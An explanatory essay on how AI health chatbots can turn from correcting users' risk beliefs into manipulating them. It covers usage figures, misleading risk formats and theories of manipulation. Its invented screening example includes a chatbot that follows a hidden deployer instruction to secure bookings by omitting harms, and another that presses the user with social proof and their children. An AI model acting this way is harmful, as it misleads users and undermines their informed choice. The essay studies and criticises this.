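# When an AI's Correction of a User's Health-Risk Beliefs Becomes Illegitimate Influence

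## What is an AI doing when it corrects a belief about risk?

A chatbot corrects a health-risk belief when it tells a user that something they think about a disease, a test or a vaccine is wrong, and gives evidence for a better view. People have long received such corrections from doctors, leaflets and relatives. Hundreds of millions of people now put health questions to chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language), and some organisations are testing these chatbots as a way to change people's health behaviour. Correcting a mistake usually helps someone decide, but it can also steer them towards a decision that somebody else has chosen, even when every statement in the reply is true.

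A risk belief is what a person thinks about how likely or how serious a harm is, or how much an action would change it. People can be right about one part of such a belief and wrong about another. With influenza, for example, most people have some idea of how likely they are to catch it in a given winter, how bad a case can get, how much a vaccine lowers the odds, and whether any of this applies to them. Someone may know the flu figures but think they are about the old and frail. This person's mistake is thinking the figures don't apply to them, so repeating how many people flu kills would not correct it.

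Even a complete and accurate set of risk beliefs leaves the decision open. Two people who agree about a vaccine's benefits and side effects may choose differently because one of them minds a day in bed more. (Vaccination brings in a further consideration, since it often protects other people as well.)

Chatbots do not always correct a user's false belief. Athni notes in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (2026) that language models often fail to redirect problematic questions. If a question rests on a false assumption, the chatbot may answer it without correcting the assumption.

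When a chatbot responds to a false belief, it may be informing, correcting, recommending or persuading. Informing means giving facts, whatever the listener already believes. Correcting means telling someone that a belief is wrong and giving evidence for a better one. Recommending means naming the option the speaker thinks best. Persuading means deliberately trying to get someone to adopt a particular belief or take a particular action, by any means short of force or threats.

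One reply can correct, inform, recommend and persuade. Suppose a user with asthma writes that they skip the flu jab because it gives people flu. The chatbot might answer that the injected vaccine contains no live virus and so cannot cause flu, which is a correction. It might add that a sore arm for a day or two is common (information) and that people with asthma would do well to have the jab (a recommendation). If it then mentions that the pharmacy has a slot on Thursday and asks why the user would put it off, it is persuading.

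Facts can settle whether a piece of information or a correction is right. A recommendation can be wrong even if all its facts are correct, because it also depends on a judgment about how much the person should mind each outcome. Persuasion is harder to spot because it is defined by the speaker's aim, which may not be clear from the wording. One speaker could make the remark about Thursday simply to inform, while another could make it to persuade.

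Correcting a belief is persuasion in the broad sense, since it is an attempt to change what someone believes, and this is not a fault in itself. Few people object to rational persuasion, which openly uses relevant reasons and evidence the person can examine. Objections tend to begin when a reply goes beyond the fact to what the user should do about it, or when it relies on something other than reasons.

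### The parties to the conversation

The user sees only the chatbot, but at least two other parties shape what it writes. The developer trains the underlying language model, and the deployer is the organisation that sets up the chatbot for users and decides what it is for. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A clinic, an insurer or a health ministry can instead deploy a developer's model with its own system prompt, a set of instructions to the chatbot that users normally do not see.

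Public bodies now deploy AI too. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* (July 2026) describes a triage tool in the NHS App that asks patients about their condition and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. Other deployers want to change people's minds about a particular decision. Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* reports on a trial of chatbots meant to make hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV).

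The deployer and the user of a health chatbot may understand the same exchange quite differently. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy (2023), in *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, point out that those who commission the chatbot tend to see themselves as an institution giving preventive information to large groups, so public health ethics, which focuses on the whole population, seems the natural standard. The user has what looks like a private consultation. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy argue that the user's view should prevail and that the chatbot should be held to medical ethics, which puts the individual patient first.

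This argument about standards does not settle every case. It is most convincing for a screening test, where the benefits and harms fall almost entirely on the person tested. With an infectious disease, the deployer can reply that people the user might infect also have a stake in the conversation.

### How many people ask, and what they use

About a third of American adults now take health questions to chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. An earlier poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, had put the share at 32% for the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). The share of adults who use AI tools for health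 information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to a later KFF poll (2026).

Some of these uses are closely tied to a decision. In the Pew survey, 25% of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. 18% bring up matters they are uncomfortable talking about, and the chatbot's correction may be the only one they hear. None of the survey's eight reasons was specifically about vaccines or screening, so it doesn't show how many people consult a chatbot about those decisions. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over, and many screening programmes are aimed at middle-aged and older people.

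Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of chatbot health users call the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% call it somewhat helpful. KFF found that 56% of all adults, and 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly, were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. Nobody tested whether the confident respondents could actually do so.

The companies' own counts are far larger, though they measure different things. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). Microsoft counts questions instead of people, and *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) puts the total across its consumer products at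 over 50 million a day.

Dedicated health assistants are now available alongside general chatbots, and most have appeared since late 2025. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults across the United States in July 2026. It can use medical records and wearable data that users connect, and family history that they add. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health summarise a person's records and test results, and Copilot Health also helps users search for a clinician. Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026) announced the public release of a paid Health Coach, which advises on fitness, sleep and general health.

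Two of the assistants can also recommend care or help arrange it. Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, can recommend preventive screening based on a user's health data, and Athni singles it out because licensed clinicians also review the records. Amazon's assistant reads a patient's medical records before answering and can help book an appointment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*. So existing technology would be enough for a chatbot to use information about a user's family, bring up a test and offer to arrange it.

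### Some words for influence

Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to decide based on their own values and an adequate understanding. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy count informed consent, truth-telling and confidentiality as parts of respecting autonomy in medicine. An informed choice is one made with adequate knowledge and in line with the person's own values. A person can therefore make an informed choice to decline a test, and may fail to make one if they have the test because they were told to in a letter.

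Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's decision for that person's own good. Pressing someone to get vaccinated for the sake of a frail neighbour is not paternalism, though it may be objectionable.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices while leaving every option open. A clinic nudges patients when it sends them letters with an appointment already booked, which they are free to cancel. Coercion uses force or threats, as when an employer tells staff to get vaccinated or lose their jobs. A chatbot that only talks has little opportunity to coerce anyone.

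Manipulation is influence that works by tricking a person, leading them into a mistake or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, and some cases count as manipulation under one theory but not another.

### One false belief, four replies

The following case and its figures are invented. A user has declined a screening test for a disease that can kill. They tell a chatbot that they have no risk because nobody in their family has had it. But people without a family history do die of this disease, and the figures for them are as follows.

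| Of 1,000 people with no family history | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of the disease within ten years | 4 | 3 |
| Have a false alarm | 0 | 100 |
| Undergo treatment they did not need | 0 | 5 |

A false alarm here is a test result that suggests disease in someone who does not have it. Unnecessary treatment is treatment for a condition that would never have caused the person problems.

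The user is wrong to think the risk is nil, but not by much, since only 4 in 1,000 people who are never screened will die of the disease in the next ten years. Screening 1,000 people prevents one death but causes 100 false alarms and 5 courses of needless treatment. Whether to be screened is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that well-informed people reasonably differ because they weigh the benefits and harms differently. Correcting the user's belief therefore removes a bad reason for declining the test, but doesn't show that declining was the wrong choice.

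Suppose the chatbot answers with the counts: "Having no family history does not mean you have no risk. Of 1,000 people like you, 4 die of this disease within ten years without screening, and 3 with it. Of 1,000 people who have the test, 100 get a false alarm and 5 go through treatment they did not need." There are a few possible objections to this reply. Someone chose to put the benefit before the harms, to count over ten years instead of thirty, and to mention the 4 who die instead of the 996 who do not. The reply also gives only numbers, which may not help a user who wanted to know what a sensible doctor would do. Gross and colleagues maintain that "most people don't need more information" and need help to make sense of what they have. Does respect for the user's decision require the chatbot to stop at the numbers, or is it failing to give the user help they need?

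The percentage reply is shorter: "Having no family history does not bring your risk down to nil. Screening cuts deaths from this disease by 25%." This is also true, but a 25% cut could mean a fall from 4 deaths to 3 or from 400 to 300, and a user who has just learned that their risk is not nil cannot tell which. The reply also omits false alarms and needless treatment. However, no reply contains everything, and the user can always ask for more. If the user replaces a slightly low estimate of their risk with one that is much too high, and books the test because of it, has the chatbot corrected them?

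In the family reply, the chatbot gives the counts in full, including the harms, so the user learns everything the counts alone would have told them. It then adds, "Most people your age have had this test. And think of your children, who need you." What other people do is not evidence about this user's risk, though it might be a sign that many have weighed the matter and decided in favour. The mention of the children is more difficult, because it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is reminding the user of something they care about or using it to sway them. Staying alive for their children may be the user's strongest reason, and a close friend might well mention it. But the user did not bring them up in this conversation. The chatbot may know of them from an earlier one, since products such as ChatGPT can store memories from past chats. Personalisation (using facts about a user to choose what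 the chatbot says) can fit the risk estimate to the person, as family history does here, or it can fit the appeal. The children make no difference to the 4 in 1,000, so mentioning them fits the appeal.

The last reply, the booking reply, reads: "Having no family history does not bring your risk down to nil. Of 1,000 people like you, 4 die of this disease within ten years without screening, and 3 with it. Like any test, it sometimes gives a false alarm. I can show you the available times if that would be useful." Its tone is more level than the family reply's, and nothing in it is false. But the deployer's system prompt instructs the chatbot to secure a booking, and the chatbot has chosen its facts accordingly. It gives numbers for deaths but not for false alarms, and it omits the 5 people who go through needless treatment. The user cannot see the instruction and has no particular reason to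 suspect one.

A chatbot with no such instruction, trying only to be brief, could produce exactly the same sentences, and its user would go to the test knowing just as much. That user might have as much reason to complain, so the hidden aim may not be what makes the influence wrong.

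## How can accurate risk figures mislead?

In the screening example, one reply gave the test's benefit as a 25% cut in deaths, and the other gave it as 3 deaths in 1,000 people instead of 4. Both are true and describe the same result, but people tend to think better of a test after hearing the percentage.

### One result in five formats

The relative risk reduction is the fall in risk divided by the risk without screening, (4 − 3) ÷ 4, or 25%. The absolute risk reduction is the fall itself, 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The number needed to screen is how many people must have the test for one of them to avoid dying of the disease. It equals 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction, 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000.

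| Format | The same result |
|---|---|
| Relative reduction | Screening cuts deaths from the disease by 25% |
| Absolute reduction | Screening lowers the ten-year chance of dying of the disease by 0.1 percentage points |
| Counts | 3 people in 1,000 die of the disease within ten years instead of 4 |
| Number needed to screen | 1,000 people must have the test for one to avoid dying of the disease |
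| Gain frame | Screening raises the ten-year chance of not dying of the disease from 99.6% to 99.7% |

The harms, 100 false alarms and 5 courses of needless treatment, are also expressed per 1,000 people. Someone who has the counts can weigh these harms against the one death prevented and can also calculate the 25%, but no one can recover the counts from the 25% alone.

The invented figures are close to the real ones for mammography. Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel (2010) note in *Misleading communication of risk* that health pamphlets advertise a benefit of 20% or 25%, which corresponds to a fall from about five deaths in 1,000 women to four. In a survey of about 5,000 women in nine European countries, 92% either overestimated the benefit at least tenfold or did not know it. The survey can't show that the pamphlets caused this, since the women may have got their ideas elsewhere. The evidence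 from 150 gynaecologists is stronger because they were asked directly what a 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer means. Of these, 31% answered that 25 or 250 fewer women would die for every 1,000 screened.

### How readers respond to each format

Experiments can separate the effect of a risk figure's format from people's prior beliefs. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an older study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. *Knowing Your Chances*, by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, describes a similar effect among Danish general practitioners, 91% of whom would recommend a drug based on its relative risk reduction and 63% based on its absolute risk reduction.

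Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* pooled 35 studies. Relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure leaned further towards the treatment than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute one. The two groups did about equally well on tests of understanding, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference either way. None of the studies measured what people did afterwards.

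*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 101 studies, reached the same conclusion about relative figures. It also found that people form stronger intentions after reading an anecdote, hearing what others chose, or seeing a picture that shows only the people affected. The family reply in the screening example used the second of these when it mentioned that most people of the user's age had had the test.

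Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on a live BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw that eating mushrooms lowered the chances of the condition by 50%. Others saw that about 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions a week had it, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one. In a survey afterwards, completed by 1,093 readers, the researchers asked 189 who had seen only the percentage to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were close (17 in 100 for the higher risk and 9 for the lower), but 97% of them got the figures wrong. Their estimates of the higher risk were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for readers who had seen the counts.

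This comparison is a little unfair, since one group had to guess and the other only had to remember, but readers who see only a percentage do have to guess. Readers found the two versions equally interesting. They also rated the percentage version as just as easy to understand, unless the survey had first asked them for the absolute risks. Apparently many did not notice that the absolute risks were missing until the survey asked for them.

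Absolute figures can also be misread. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* gave dentists a treatment benefit in either relative or absolute terms, and most misread it whichever format they saw. Many who were told that a treatment was 25% effective against a 4% risk of losing several teeth concluded that 25 patients in 100 would benefit, when the correct number is 1. Cochrane found that people understood the number needed to treat, the equivalent for drugs of the number needed to screen, less well than either kind of percentage.

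Relative figures also have a proper use. Farmer and colleagues mention seat belts, which are an easy way to avoid a rare but terrible outcome. In that case, it may be more sensible to tell people the proportional change.

Of the formats in the table, the gain frame makes the benefit look smallest. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication. When the medication was described as halving the risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% said yes. When it was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% did. These descriptions differ in two ways, because the first gives a relative reduction in deaths and the second an absolute rise in survival. Farmer and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison that used absolute figures in both versions. In that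 comparison, 68% of doctors judged a drug effective when they read of lower mortality, and 52% did when they read of the equivalent rise in survival.

Such reactions can be reasonable. People may treat the choice of frame as a hint about what the speaker recommends, so a user who reads about deaths prevented by the test may infer that the chatbot recommends it.

### Benefits in one format, harms in another

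Neither harm in the screening example has a relative figure. Nobody who skips the test gets a false alarm from it, so the starting risk is zero and there is nothing to divide by. A writer who wants percentages can easily end up with a 25% cut in deaths and a 0.5% chance of needless treatment, both of them correct. A reader who compares 25 with 0.5 will think the benefit fifty times as common as the harm. In fact needless treatment happens to five times as many people as the benefit does. (One death prevented may still matter more than five needless treatments, but that is for the user to weigh.)

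Mismatched reporting means giving benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute ones. Brown (2025), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, gives the example of a drug that cuts heart attack risk by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury, and argues that such one-sided information is unethical when it passes for neutral.

Gigerenzer and colleagues found an example in a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy, which promised protection against colorectal cancer "by up to more than 50 percent" and put the possible increase in breast cancer at 0.6%, or six in 1,000. But the 50% came to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the therapy caused more cancer than it prevented. When researchers showed the leaflet to 80 women, 60 concluded the opposite. The breast cancer count was of little help without a matching count for colorectal cancer.

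### What a positive result means

Test results produce a confusion of their own. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, take a mammogram that comes back positive for 90% of women who have breast cancer. It is easy to hear this as a 90% chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. To find that chance one also needs to know how common the cancer is (0.8% of women in their example) and how often the test is positive in women without it (7%). Bayes's theorem, the rule for reversing a probability of this kind, then gives

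(0.008 × 0.90) ÷ (0.008 × 0.90 + 0.992 × 0.07) ≈ 0.09.

The same calculation is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts that follow one group of people through the test. Of 1,000 women, 8 have breast cancer, and about 7 of them test positive. Of the 992 without it, about 69 also test positive. So about 7 of the 76 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer.

Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists a question like this in percentages. The best answer was about one in ten, and only 21% chose it. They also describe a study of obstetricians interpreting a positive test for Down's syndrome in an unborn child, in which one in 21 answered correctly with percentages and 13 in 20 with natural frequencies. Cochrane's pooled figures also show that people understand natural frequencies better than percentages for tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural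 frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports that natural frequencies are less suited to several tests in a row, where odds work better.

A chatbot that wanted to reassure an anxious user, or to frighten a complacent one, could quote the 90% or the 9% truthfully.

### Time spans, survival rates and death tolls

A risk figure means little without a time period. The risk of 4 in 1,000 in the screening example covers ten years. Over one year it is 1 in 2,500, and over thirty years it would be about 12 in 1,000 if the yearly risk stayed the same.

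Accurate figures can also mislead when they cover different periods for benefits and harms. The 7% false-positive rate applies to a single mammogram. If every round carried an independent 7% chance, a woman screened every year for ten years would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. Gigerenzer and colleagues give a similar figure of one in two women over ten years of annual screening. A reply that compared the deaths prevented over ten years with the false alarms from one mammogram would make false alarms look about one-seventh as common as they are.

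Screening can raise five-year survival rates without extending anyone's life, because survival is counted from diagnosis and screening makes diagnosis earlier. Gigerenzer and colleagues imagine a group of men whose prostate cancer is diagnosed at 67, after symptoms appear, and who all die at 70. Their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the men still die at 70, the rate is 100%.

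Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, and this raises the survival rate too. If 440 of 1,000 men with progressive cancer are alive after five years, the survival rate is 44%. If screening adds 2,000 men with harmless cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected, the rate rises to 81% (2,440 of 3,000), but the same number of men die. For these reasons, *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, the longer paper behind the magazine article, recommends mortality rates over survival rates.

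Large totals mislead in a simpler way. Brown points out that health bodies recommending a screening test sometimes report how many people die of the cancer, but readers can't learn from that number how much the test would lower their own chance of dying. In a country with ten million people like the user in the screening example, 40,000 would die of the cancer in ten years. Screening everyone would prevent 10,000 of those deaths, but it would also cause a million false alarms and 50,000 courses of needless treatment. A health minister needs these totals to plan a programme, but a chatbot that opened with 40,000 deaths would be giving the user a planning figure instead of their own risk, which is still 4 in 1,000.

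As Brown notes, communicators also tend to leave out how uncertain the evidence is. Giving counts does not fix this. The research behind the mushroom story was cross-sectional, meaning it recorded people's diets and diagnoses at about the same time. It therefore could not establish whether mushrooms protect anyone or whether people with failing memories eat fewer of them. Although the effect may not exist, both versions of the story told readers that eating mushrooms "lowered the chances" of impairment, and the version with counts described the size of the effect more clearly.

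### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that the newer, third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the legs or lungs. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors and in an emergency announcement to the media, and many women stopped taking the pill.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer supply the absolute figures. About 3 in 20,000 women on the older pills had a clot, and about 6 in 20,000 on the newer ones. Women who took no pill had a risk of about 2 in 20,000, and in pregnancy the risk was 12 in 20,000. A woman who gave up the newer pill and became pregnant had therefore doubled her risk of a clot in trying to reduce it. (Neither this account nor the one in *Knowing Your Chances* gives the period that the figures cover, which a woman would also have needed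 to know.)

In 1996 there were 177,225 abortions in England and Wales, more than 13,500 above the year before and the first rise in five years, according to The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare*. It is hard to say how much of this rise was due to the reported doubling of risk, because no trial randomised women to receive a better-worded letter, and family planning experts thought at the time that poor contraceptive services had made things worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer find that both conceptions and abortions rose most among teenagers, and that the extra abortions equalled more than half of the extra conceptions. This at least suggests that many of the pregnancies were unwanted.

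The committee had a defensible reason to speak. A doctor choosing between two pills that prevent pregnancy equally well would want to know that one causes twice as many clots, which means 150 more clots among a million users. The relative figure was a fair guide to that choice. But many women were deciding whether to keep taking the pill at all, and for that they needed to know the risks of taking nothing and of being pregnant.

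### Personal risk estimates

A figure for the user's own risk seems to avoid much of this, and a chatbot with access to someone's medical records is well placed to offer one. But every personal figure comes from a group of other people, and somebody has to choose the group. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 patients in 100 would have a problem, but many patients thought they would have trouble in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. The group that a percentage refers to is called its reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, advises stating the reference class and the time interval.

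Stating the reference class doesn't settle which figure applies to a person, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the user in the screening example is 52, smokes and has no family history of the disease. The death rate might be 5 in 1,000 for everybody in their fifties, 4 for people with no family history and 8 for smokers. All three figures would be accurate and would describe groups that include this user. The dispute over which one should be called the user's risk is partly about evidence and partly about who has the authority to settle it.

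Narrowing the group until it matches the user in every known respect makes the risk figure more personal, but also less certain because the group is smaller. If 4,000 of a million people die, the true rate is very probably between 3.9 and 4.1 in 1,000. If 2 of 500 closely matched people die, the observed rate is also 4 in 1,000, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 14 in 1,000. A chatbot could print either figure as "0.4%", without showing that the second is much less certain.

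Risk calculators deal with the shortage of people by estimating the effect of each factor separately and then combining them. This reduces the uncertainty from small numbers but assumes that the factors combine the way the calculator combines them. The chatbot relies on a similar assumption when it uses the risk to calculate the benefit. If smokers have a risk of 8 in 1,000 and screening cuts it by 25%, the test prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 smokers instead of 1. But the 25% may come from a trial with few smokers, so the reduction for smokers could be different.

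Missing data can also make a risk figure misleading. A record with no entry for family history may mean that no relative had the disease, that nobody asked, or that the patient is adopted and doesn't know. Suppose the risk is 4 in 1,000 without a family history and 8 in 1,000 with one, and a tenth of people have one. Software that treats the blank as "none" will show the user only the number 4, and software that fills in the average will show only 4.4. A user who does have a family history faces a risk of 8, about double either figure.

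Personal risk estimates seem to help people decide about screening. Cochrane's *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests* covers 41 trials with 28,700 participants, found in searches up to March 2012. In the three trials that measured informed choice, 45.2% of people who received personalised information made an informed choice, compared with 20.2% of those who received general information. More than half of the people with personalised information still did not make an informed choice. Some of the programmes also included more than a personal estimate, so the estimate may not account for the whole difference.

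The effect on attendance was much smaller. When people received a risk score or category, their odds of having the test rose by 15%, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. If half of people would have gone anyway, about 53% would go after receiving a score or category. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour*, a separate review, found no effect on attendance. So telling people their own risk probably does little to get them tested, and the case for doing it depends on how well it helps them decide.

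### How chatbots present risk

Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, examined whether chatbots supply the figures people need to make an informed choice about screening. They asked about mammography and the PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. The models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5-Flash and Mistral's mistral-large-2402, all from 2024 or earlier. Raters scored each answer on two scales without knowing which model had written it. One was MAPPinfo, an established checklist for health information in general. The other was ebmNucleus, which the researchers developed from a German guideline and which focuses on points such as the numbers for benefit and harm and the meaning of a positive result.

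In one study, researchers wrote 36 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot each one 20 times, for 2,160 answers in total. Some questions were vague and asked only about "the advantage" of a test, while others asked for the absolute effect. The chatbots gave better answers to better-informed questions. But even on the best-informed questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the maximum, and Mistral's chatbot did only somewhat better.

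In the other study, 300 adults from an online panel, chosen to resemble the population of Great Britain, asked their own questions about breast or prostate screening. They could send up to four messages, and a typical message was seven words long. The answers scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. Half the participants had first seen a tip to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. The tip raised the scores moderately, but they remained well below the standard.

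These scores probably make the chatbots look worse than they were. Participants were supposed to ask about screening in general, but 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on details of a particular test. MAPPinfo was designed for brochures and websites, and has criteria for authorship and graphics that a chat reply can hardly meet. But people at home also ask vague questions. A user who has never heard of absolute risk will not ask for it, and someone with a false belief about a test is unlikely to know which figure would correct it.

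Other researchers have rated chatbots as much more accurate. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* reviewed nine studies of screening and prevention, eight of which reported accuracy between 64% and 95%. These studies compared the models' recommendations with those of clinicians or published guidelines, so a chatbot could score well by naming the right test at the right age, even if it gave no figures for benefit or harm.

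In a more recent audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok, researchers judged nearly half of the answers problematic, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice*. Missing context was a more common fault than error: about 30% of answers lacked full context, and 19.6% were inaccurate or misleading. The questions were not neutral and covered topics prone to misinformation, as Machine Learning for Science (2026) points out, so the rate of problematic answers may well be lower for ordinary questions.

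People don't always do better when they write the information themselves, either. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* cites an evaluation of 30 English-language websites on bowel cancer screening, which scored an average of 45% of the maximum on DISCERN, an older quality scale. The scales differ too much to compare this score with the 17%. Newer models have replaced the three that Rebitschek and colleagues tested, and may give fuller figures. The researchers doubted that greater ability alone would be enough, because they saw no sign that developers train models on the standards for presenting evidence.

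### What accuracy has to include

At a minimum, accuracy requires that statements be true and that each figure be correct for the group and period it describes. The percentage reply meets this standard, as did the hormone therapy leaflet.

Accuracy also requires selecting facts fairly. A reply about screening should include the benefits and any harms that might change the user's mind, give both for the same number of people over the same period, and mention any serious doubt about the evidence. It can leave out a sore arm after a blood test, but it must mention the risk of being treated for a disease that would never have caused trouble.

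Finally, the user should come away with a true overall impression. This depends on the reader as well as the text, since the dentists misread figures that were fair. No chatbot can prevent every misreading, but many are predictable, and asking people what they believe after reading a reply can reveal them. For instance, they could be asked how many deaths they think the test prevents among 1,000 people. If most users of the percentage reply answered 250, the reply would have misinformed them, even though its one figure was true.

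By these standards the booking reply is inaccurate even though all its statements are true, because its incomplete account of the harms will probably leave the user thinking the test is safer than it is.

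## When does influence become manipulation?

To call a reply manipulative is to criticize how it influences the user, rather than its accuracy. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving reasons. He could exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or play on her fears. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but a single definition is hard to find because exaggeration tricks Tonya, while nagging only pressures her.

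### From persuasion to coercion

The standard scheme in bioethics comes from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. It places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which they define as influence by irresistible threats of harm. Manipulation changes a person's options, or how the person sees them, by means that are neither rational nor coercive. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

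The scheme handles this case well because it treats pressure as a matter of degree. It also counts withholding or slanting information and exploiting guilt or fear as manipulation. But it is broad enough to include acts that few people would call manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out that a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating the students, as would someone who flatters a tired spouse to cheer them up.

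Blumenthal-Barby therefore drops the word "manipulation" and divides the middle of the range into categories. Reason-bypassing influence works without engaging a person's reasoning, and often without their noticing, as framing and defaults do. Reason-countering influence works against a person's reasoning through emotion, desire or social pressure, and the person usually notices it. Omitting information or options is a separate category. An influence's category can depend on context. Someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without thinking about it, which is reason-bypassing. An employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers will feel the pressure, which is reason-countering. The line "Most people your age have had this test" in the family reply could work either way.

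### Getting round a person's judgement

Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The clearest case would be subliminal advertising as people imagine it (the real kind is probably much weaker), in which a hidden message to drink Coke sends viewers to the shop without any thought. But a definition that requires manipulation to bypass thought completely would exclude all of Irving's tactics and all four replies, while one that includes every influence other than a reason would cover dressing well for a job interview.

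Moti Gorin's definition avoids the first problem. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen even when the person being influenced reasons perfectly well. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* retells Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because they seem the most likely way to win. The politician does not care whether the arguments are true. Some people will find it odd to call this manipulation, since the voters can check the arguments for themselves.

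Another question is which reasons the influence should track. A doctor may think the user in the screening example has good medical reasons to take the test, while the user strongly wants to avoid needless treatment. Because the decision depends partly on the user's preferences, a reply that tracked only the medical reasons would miss others that matter.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to influence someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. A likely example is an advertisement for an expensive credit card that emphasises a low introductory rate and shows happy people with their purchases. The customer has a choice, but the advertisement does little to help them think about what the card will cost.

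The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. It also lets him exclude a passenger's warning of an imminent crash, even though the driver has no time to deliberate. Other cases are harder to exclude. People are often right to respond without reflection, for example when they find a food appetising. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that many influences that never aim at reflection are harmless.

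Sunstein has since described manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He demonstrated it in an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), by saying how sad he would be if people disliked his book, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope. Anyone who hears such a plea can recognize it, so if it is trickery, trickery must include more than causing false beliefs.

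### Leading someone into a mistake

Noggle's own account explains how a guilt trip can be a trick. In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, causing false beliefs, groundless suspicion and a fixation on a handkerchief. The account suits risk communication because a true statement can also lead to a mistake. A user may learn the right figure but become far too frightened by it, or think of nothing else.

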